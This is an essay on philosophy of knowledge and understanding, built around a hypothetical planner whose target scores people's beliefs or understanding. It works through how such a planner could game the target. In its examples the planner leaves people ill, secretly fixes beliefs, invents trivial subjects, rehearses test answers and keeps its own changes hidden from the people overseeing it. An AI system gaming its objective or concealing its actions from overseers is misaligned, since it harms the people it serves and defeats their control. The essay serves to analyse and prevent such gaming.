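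The comparison stops every version of Belief-fixing, because the tower would have been 37 metres tall without the planner. It stops the Simplified world for the same reason, and people there also lose the points they had for knowing about the town. It nearly stops Self-reference. A man with 1,000 ordinary beliefs would have had them anyway, so he gets credit for noticing them, but he gets none for the long list of entries about entries, which wouldn't have existed. Trivia is unaffected as long as people learn the lengths of doors and spoons, which would have been the same in either world.

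The comparison has serious drawbacks, though. Suppose 30 of the 100 people in the town have a chronic disease, and each of them knows 40 facts about it, such as which days the fever comes and how much medicine to take. If the planner cures them, those facts no longer hold, and the town loses 1,200 points. The patients learn that they can climb the stairs again, but this adds no points, because it would have been false without the planner. Curing the disease therefore lowers the town's score, so a planner with this target would leave people ill.

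To avoid this, the target could freeze people's points for any fact that the planner changes, so that they neither gain nor lose by the change. A cure would then lose no points. But clearing away the town would lose none either, and it might even raise the score if it left people with more time for physics. The planner would also have no reason to tell people what it had done, which they need to know if they want to keep it under control. If it moved a bridge, nobody would earn a point by learning the new location, even though people who didn't know about the move might drive into the river.

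Somebody also has to decide what the world would be like without the planner's actions. "If the planner had done nothing" could mean that the planner was never built, that it was switched off this morning, or that the old school board was still in place, and the tower might have a different height in each case. A planner that made the estimate itself would gain by concluding that the parish was about to raise the tower anyway. An outside body could instead use a record of the town made at the start, but within a few years the record would have the wrong mayor and the wrong price of bread, and people would get no credit for knowing the right ones.

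Estimating what would have happened avoids that difficulty, but the estimate gets harder every year. Even Teaching changes the town, since some pupils become chemists instead of bakers, marry different people and open different shops. Truths about the people of the town therefore gradually drop out of the score, although truths about gravity and the Roman Empire remain because they are the same in both worlds. If the planner's lessons even slightly changed the time at which a couple met, their daughter might not exist in the untouched world, in which case nothing her father learned about her would count.

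## Requiring understanding instead of belief

Beliefs about trivia met every version of the explanation requirement, because once people have measured a door, its length does explain their belief about its length. The writer of a target could require more than well-founded beliefs and give people credit only for *understanding*, a grasp of how facts depend on one another, which they show by explaining the facts and answering new questions about them.

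### Ten facts about a fire

Suppose a house burns down, and Ruth and Tom know the same ten facts about the fire. Two identical heaters were drawing 25 amps through a wire that could safely carry 15. The fuse would blow only above 30 amps. The wire ran behind the kitchen wall, surrounded by dry newspaper. The smoke alarm had no battery, and the door to the stairs was open. The fire began at two in the morning, a neighbour phoned the fire brigade at twenty past, and the roof fell in at three.

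The counting rule gives each of them ten points, but only Ruth can say what would have prevented the fire. Let $c$ be the current that the heaters draw, $f$ the current at which the fuse blows, and $w$ the current that the wire can safely carry. In this simplified story, the newspaper catches fire exactly when

$$\min(c,f)>w$$

On the night of the fire, the left side of the formula was 25 and the right side was 15. Ruth doesn't need the formula to see what happens when one of the values changes. A 15-amp fuse would have prevented the fire. So would switching off one heater, which would have cut the current to 12.5 amps. A battery in the smoke alarm would have woken the family, but the house would still have caught fire. Tom can only guess at all this. If someone tells him about the 15-amp fuse, he has an eleventh fact, but he still can't work out what a thicker wire would have done.

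Many philosophers think Ruth's ability sets understanding apart. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), a mechanic who understands engines can make sense of one she has never seen and anticipate how changing one part will affect the others. Grimm compares what the mechanic has in mind to a map that adjusts when one of its values changes. Strevens (2024) proposes that people grasp a property to the extent that they can recognise instances of it. Ruth would pass that test if she noticed an overloaded wire in somebody else's house.

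A person can state the reason for a claim without understanding why the claim is true. The moral philosopher Alison Hills describes someone who accepts on another person's word that giving to charity is right because we owe help to the very needy. He may have only a vague idea of how the two claims are connected, and so be unable to draw further conclusions from them.

Feeling that you understand isn't enough either, since conspiracy theories give many people that feeling. Some philosophers say that understanding means grasping how our own beliefs fit together, and others say it means grasping how things in the world depend on each other. The second view is a safer target, because a planner that scored only how well people's beliefs fit together could meet its target by teaching everyone the same coherent but false story.

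### Why it might be the better good

Jonathan Kvanvig thinks every truth gives us some reason to know it, but also that philosophers have paid too much attention to knowledge. He argues that knowledge is no more valuable than justified true belief, because nobody has shown that ruling out Gettier's cases adds any value. He thinks understanding is more valuable than its parts because the person has combined pieces of information into a whole. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Berit Brogaard objects that Kvanvig unfairly compares knowing a single fact with understanding a whole subject, when knowing a whole subject also requires coherent beliefs.

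Grimm (2011), in *The Value of Understanding*, makes the comparison fairer by contrasting understanding why a house burned down with merely knowing that it burned down because of faulty wiring. He uses the same event for both because it would be implausible to say that any understanding is better than any knowledge. Someone who understands why a feather fell to the left isn't obviously better off than someone who knows that God exists, supposing that this is true.

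Grimm thinks that someone who understands mirrors the world more deeply. A pupil who accepts Newton's second law on her teacher's word has a true belief, but she doesn't see how force, mass and acceleration vary together. Grimm also uses Lewis Carroll's story of the Tortoise and Achilles. The Tortoise agrees that if certain premises are true then a certain conclusion must be true, and has Achilles write this in a notebook. The Tortoise accepts one such statement after another but never sees that the conclusion follows. A planner with a counting rule would willingly keep adding entries to the notebook, even though none of them would help the Tortoise see this.

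Duncan Pritchard adds that knowledge often fails to satisfy our curiosity. If a reliable source tells you that the moon's gravity causes the tides, you know why they rise and fall, but you will probably keep asking until you see how the moon could do that.

Linda Zagzebski gives a different reason. She thinks people can tell from the inside that they understand something, whereas they can know something without knowing that they know it. This is hard to believe, since for centuries people thought they understood how black bile caused melancholy. Grimm suggests that we can tell from the inside only whether we have grasped a model of the world, not whether the model is accurate. A believer in astrology has grasped a model too. He may enjoy the feeling that everything makes sense, but most of us want things to make sense because we have got them right.

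Another possible reason we prefer Ruth's position to Tom's is that it is more useful, since she could make the next house safe. Grimm sees little reason to doubt that we value understanding because it helps us predict and control things, and more reason to doubt that we value it purely for its own sake. If so, understanding could still be worth aiming for, but a planner would be promoting it partly as a means to other goods, which a target could measure directly.

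### Is understanding an achievement?

Pritchard's main argument starts from the premises that achievements are good for their own sake and that understanding something is always an achievement. Knowledge often isn't, as when Jenny asked a stranger for directions. For Pritchard, a success that comes from ability is an achievement only if the person overcomes a significant obstacle or uses a significant level of ability. Otherwise, picking up a mug of tea would be an achievement.

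Whiting (2012), in *Epistemic Value and Achievement*, replies that understanding is often easy. He sees slugs on his lettuces and realises why the lettuces are failing, or sees his son knock over a glass and understands why there is milk on the floor. If his son comes in from the garden and tells him about the slugs, he understands just as well, though his son did the work. If Pritchard counts these as uses of significant ability, his standard is so low that lifting a mug may also count as an achievement, but if he raises it, some understanding isn't an achievement.

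Carter and Gordon give similar examples in *On Pritchard, Objectual Understanding and the Value Problem*. Understanding why M-theory, a theory in physics, needs eleven dimensions takes a great deal of ability, while understanding that the tumble-dryer has stopped because somebody unplugged it takes very little. A novice fire officer and an expert on combustion may both understand why a house burned down, but the expert can answer far more questions about it. Carter and Gordon conclude that the special value belongs to a rich understanding of a wide subject, such as a science, a person or a period of history.

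Grimm defends part of Pritchard's view. If a fire chief explains why your house burned down, you may deserve the credit for grasping the explanation, even though the chief deserves the credit for its truth. But the person who grasps an explanation doesn't always deserve the credit for doing so. In the *Meno*, Socrates leads a slave boy through a geometrical proof so carefully that Socrates seems to deserve most of the credit for the boy's grasp of it.

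Whiting has a deeper objection, which would apply even if understanding always took hard work. Whether something is an achievement depends on how it came about. Climbing Everest is an achievement, but it doesn't follow that sitting on the summit is one or has any value. So the argument could explain at most why it is good to *come to* understand something, not why it is good to go on understanding it.

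A defender of Pritchard might answer that the climb is separate from the sitting, whereas understanding something partly consists in having succeeded through ability. Whiting compares this to winning a competition to make the world's largest rubber-band ball. Nobody can be the winner without having succeeded through skill, yet being the winner years later doesn't seem valuable at all. He admits that these comparisons don't settle the question.

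A target should score what people understand now, rather than how often they come to understand something. If the planner got a point each time someone came to understand a subject, it could teach a woman 100 subjects, make her forget them, and repeat this every year. After fifty years it would have 5,000 points from her, but only 100 from a neighbour who learned the same subjects once and remembered them. The planner could also put obstacles in her way so that more of her successes counted as achievements. Grimm's argument about mirroring supports scoring current understanding, because it concerns the state of a person's mind and not the effort behind it.

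### Whether it is only knowledge of causes

Someone might say that Ruth just knows more facts than Tom, such as that the fire depended on the fuse. Aristotle thought of understanding as knowledge of causes, and Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding a Species of Knowledge?*, defends the idea that understanding is a kind of knowledge. He argues that we can't always tell whether we have it, and that the sort of luck in Gettier's cases can keep us from having it.

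The main argument on the other side is that some kinds of luck rule out knowledge but not understanding. Imagine that your house has burned down and the street outside is full of people dressed as fire officers, all but one of whom would lie to you. By chance you ask the real one, who tells you about the wiring. Pritchard thinks you understand why the house burned down but don't know why, because you could so easily have asked a liar. Kvanvig goes further, arguing that someone could understand the history of the Comanche from a book full of errors if the reader's dyslexia happened to turn all the errors into truths. Baumberger also holds that understanding needs no condition ruling out this kind of luck, though it does need justification that is internal to the person. Studies of how people in general judge such cases have given mixed results.

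The two sides disagree about some forms of Belief-fixing, such as secretly fitting the valve that lets the north wind dry up the well. On Kvanvig's view, people might now understand why the well is dry. Pritchard would say they don't, because they are right only by the kind of luck found in Gettier's cases. The writer of a target can avoid taking sides by asking people more questions, such as whether the well would still dry up if somebody removed the valve. People who have never heard of the valve will get this wrong.

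New questions are also needed if understanding is just a kind of knowledge. Otherwise the planner could write out everything Ruth knows as separate sentences, such as "A 15-amp fuse would have prevented the fire", and have Tom memorise them. Grimm mentions Philip Kitcher's observation that science students often do well on test questions that require memory and badly on those that require them to apply a law to a particular case.

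### Scoring the five policies

A simple target for understanding is

$$U=\sum_i\sum_s a(i,s)$$

Here $s$ runs over subjects, such as the river or the human heart, and $a(i,s)$ is the share of new questions about $s$ that person $i$ can answer correctly and for the right reasons. This share can't be higher than 1, so a person gains nothing by going over a subject she has already mastered.

Suppose the town has 100 subjects and people can at first answer 20 per cent of the questions about each. Teaching raises this to 60 per cent. The table gives each person's total score and a possible alternative target, the average score over the subjects in his or her surroundings.

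| Policy | Total score | Average for the person's surroundings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No policy | 20 | 0.20 |
| Teaching | 60 | 0.60 |
| Trivia | 21 | 0.21 |
| Self-reference | 21 | 0.21 |
| Belief-fixing | 20 | 0.20 |
| Simplified world | 21 | 1.00 |

If welfare depends on understanding instead of belief, a million tape-measure readings add only one subject, how to measure with a tape, which people mastered on the first morning. After a few entries of the list that describes itself, a man can explain why each entry leads to the next and what would happen if he skipped one. He learns nothing more about how the list works from the remaining 999,000 or so. The rule for numbering spoons and trout, which counted for two million of Hurka's explanatory units, would also be worth a single point. A schoolboy who has memorised Newton's third law as a slogan would get nothing.

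If the target requires understanding, belief-fixing doesn't count towards it, even when the planner provides good evidence afterwards. People learn from the second survey that the tower is 40 metres tall, but not why it is that height or what would make it fall.

If people remember what they understood about the town, the white plain scores badly on total understanding because the blocks add only one subject. It scores highest on average understanding because the blocks are the only subject left and people understand them completely. The total is therefore a much safer measure. The planner might also try to raise the total by letting people answer only questions about the plain, so someone has to settle the list of subjects before the planner begins.

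### Invented games and rehearsed answers

A fixed list is also necessary to stop the planner from inventing subjects. In the 2,778 hours or so that Trivia takes, the planner could teach someone 926 invented board games, at three hours each. If she can then answer 90 per cent of the questions about each game, she gains 833 points, compared with only 40 from Teaching. She also understands the games, since she can explain why a move was a mistake and say what would have happened under a different rule.

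Some philosophers would say that she has gained something. Wayne Riggs thinks that understanding even a trivial subject adds to the intellectual value of a person's life. That is easier to accept for one game than for 926 games that nobody enjoys. Carter and Gordon's preference for wide subjects would slow the planner down, but an invented game can be as intricate as M-theory. If the list of subjects leaves out invented games, the planner has no reason to teach them, but the list will also leave out any worthwhile subject that nobody has thought of yet.

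The planner can also rehearse the answers. If a fire has ten relevant features, each with two possible states, there are 1,024 possible cases. At ten seconds each, Tom could go through them all in less than three hours. With twenty features there are just over a million cases, which would take about a year of eight-hour days. With thirty it would take more than a thousand years. Learning how the features work together is much easier. Width therefore has a practical advantage, whatever it adds to the value of understanding, because people can't memorise the answer to every question about a wide subject.

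Requiring understanding works only if the planner doesn't know the questions in advance. Someone else should choose them at random after the lessons are over, and should ask people to explain their answers. Even then, a planner can learn what kinds of questions examiners tend to ask and teach little else.

### Asking people whether they understand

Testing is expensive. Asking people how well they understand things would be much cheaper, but people are poor judges of this. The psychologist Frank Keil found that we often think we understand how a helicopter stays up, or how pedals move a bicycle forward, when we are badly wrong.

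In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as a zip or a flush toilet, and then to write out step by step how some of them worked. People gave themselves lower ratings after trying to explain the devices. They overrated their knowledge of how things work far more than their knowledge of plain facts, procedures or film plots. Philip Fernbach and colleagues found a similar fall in ratings in 2013 when they asked people to explain how political policies would work.

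People may overestimate how well they understand a bicycle because they can see the pedals and wheels, and assume they could explain what they can see. Whatever the reason, a planner scored on people's ratings of their own understanding would do well by making everything look familiar and never asking anyone to explain anything. It would lose points for giving people an honest test, which would show them how little they understood.

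### With the tool and without it

People can also seem to understand something because a machine is doing the work. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested this with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2025). Some practised mathematics with an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4, a language model now several generations old. Others used a version that teachers had helped design, which gave hints instead of answers. A third group had no AI help.

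On the practice problems, students using the ordinary version scored 48 per cent higher than the third group, which had no AI help, and students using the tutoring version scored 127 per cent higher. All the students then took an exam without AI. Those who had used the ordinary version scored 17 per cent lower than the third group, while those who had used the tutoring version did about as well as the third group.

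So the students' scores with the tool were a very misleading measure of what they could do on their own. The exam tested how well they solved mathematical problems, which is only part of what philosophers mean by understanding, and the experiment doesn't show what newer systems would do. But it is a reason for whoever writes the target to test people after taking the tool away. Otherwise the planner could fully meet the target by giving everyone in town an earpiece that supplied the answers.

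This rule isn't always fair, because using a calculator doesn't make an engineer understand bridges any less. A test could let her keep the calculator and ask why a bridge would fall if a certain beam were removed. It should take away anything that would give her the explanation.

### Proofs that nobody may have grasped yet

A machine can now supply a mathematical proof before any person understands it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, produced largely by an unreleased model. They cover 372 groups of results in areas such as geometry and number theory. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough.

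OpenAI also published many of the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (late November 2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean version. The results without one are less secure. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publication because of a sign error, and revised 14 more.

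Some of the manuscripts are very hard to follow. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that he would have thrown it away if he had received it as a journal editor. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told *Scientific American* that he would probably have deleted some of the texts if a stranger had emailed them. Other mathematicians were enthusiastic, and one thought the papers he had looked at were better than others at citing earlier work.

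Suppose Lean has checked one of these proofs, and mathematicians agree that the Lean version states the original problem correctly. They can then know that the theorem is true. If none of them can follow the proof, they don't yet know why it is true, or whether it would still hold under a weaker assumption. The counting rule gives a point to everyone who believes the theorem on this evidence, while a target for understanding gives none until somebody works out how the proof goes.

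This may be temporary. A badly written proof may still be understandable, and experts often need months or years to absorb a major result. OpenAI plans to fund workshops and conferences on the results and says that later releases should explain them better, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. A planner that wanted to raise mathematicians' understanding would have reason to do the same, but under the counting rule it would do better to move on to the next 4,000 problems.

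### What people know because someone told them

Someone who trusts the computer's check is relying on testimony, or something very like it. Philosophers disagree about whether people can get understanding this way. I can give you my knowledge that the next train arrives at 4:15 just by telling you. But as Myles Burnyeat pointed out, a teacher can't be sure of passing her understanding of diabetes to her students just by expressing it. Zagzebski thinks each person has to grasp things for herself. Hills thinks understanding is a skill, and that skills are hard to pass on.

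Others think this exaggerates the difference. If you ask why I am late and I say "traffic", you understand at once because you already know how traffic delays people. Nobody else can believe something for you either, but people still pass on knowledge. It seems that testimony can give people understanding when they know enough to use it, and that teaching often consists in getting them to that point.

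Many people find it odd to decide whether eating meat is wrong by taking an expert's word for it. One explanation is that in moral questions we want to see for ourselves why something is wrong. Taking someone's word for a train time doesn't seem odd, because knowing the answer is enough. This is a reason to put more weight on understanding in some subjects than in others.

People know many of the facts that matter most in their lives, such as when they were born and who their grandparents were, because somebody told them. A patient who learns from her doctor that a tumour is benign may have no idea how the laboratory could tell, and testing her on the biology would miss why the news matters to her.

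If a target scores only understanding, this news adds nothing to her score. The same is true for a man who comes home to find his house in ashes and hears from a neighbour that his daughter got out. He doesn't know how she escaped or what would have happened if the stairs had caught fire sooner. A planner with one minute to talk to him would score higher by explaining how a fuse works than by telling him that his daughter got out.

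The target could give separate credit for plain facts about a person's own life. There would have to be a limit, or the planner would go back to collecting a million small facts about everybody. Suppose each person can choose up to 40 questions about his or her own life and earns one point for learning the answer to each. The answers are then worth as much as everything Teaching adds, and the planner has good reason to tell the man about his daughter first. But someone has to make sure that people choose their own questions, because the planner could earn points more easily by steering them toward trivial ones, such as how long their spoons are.
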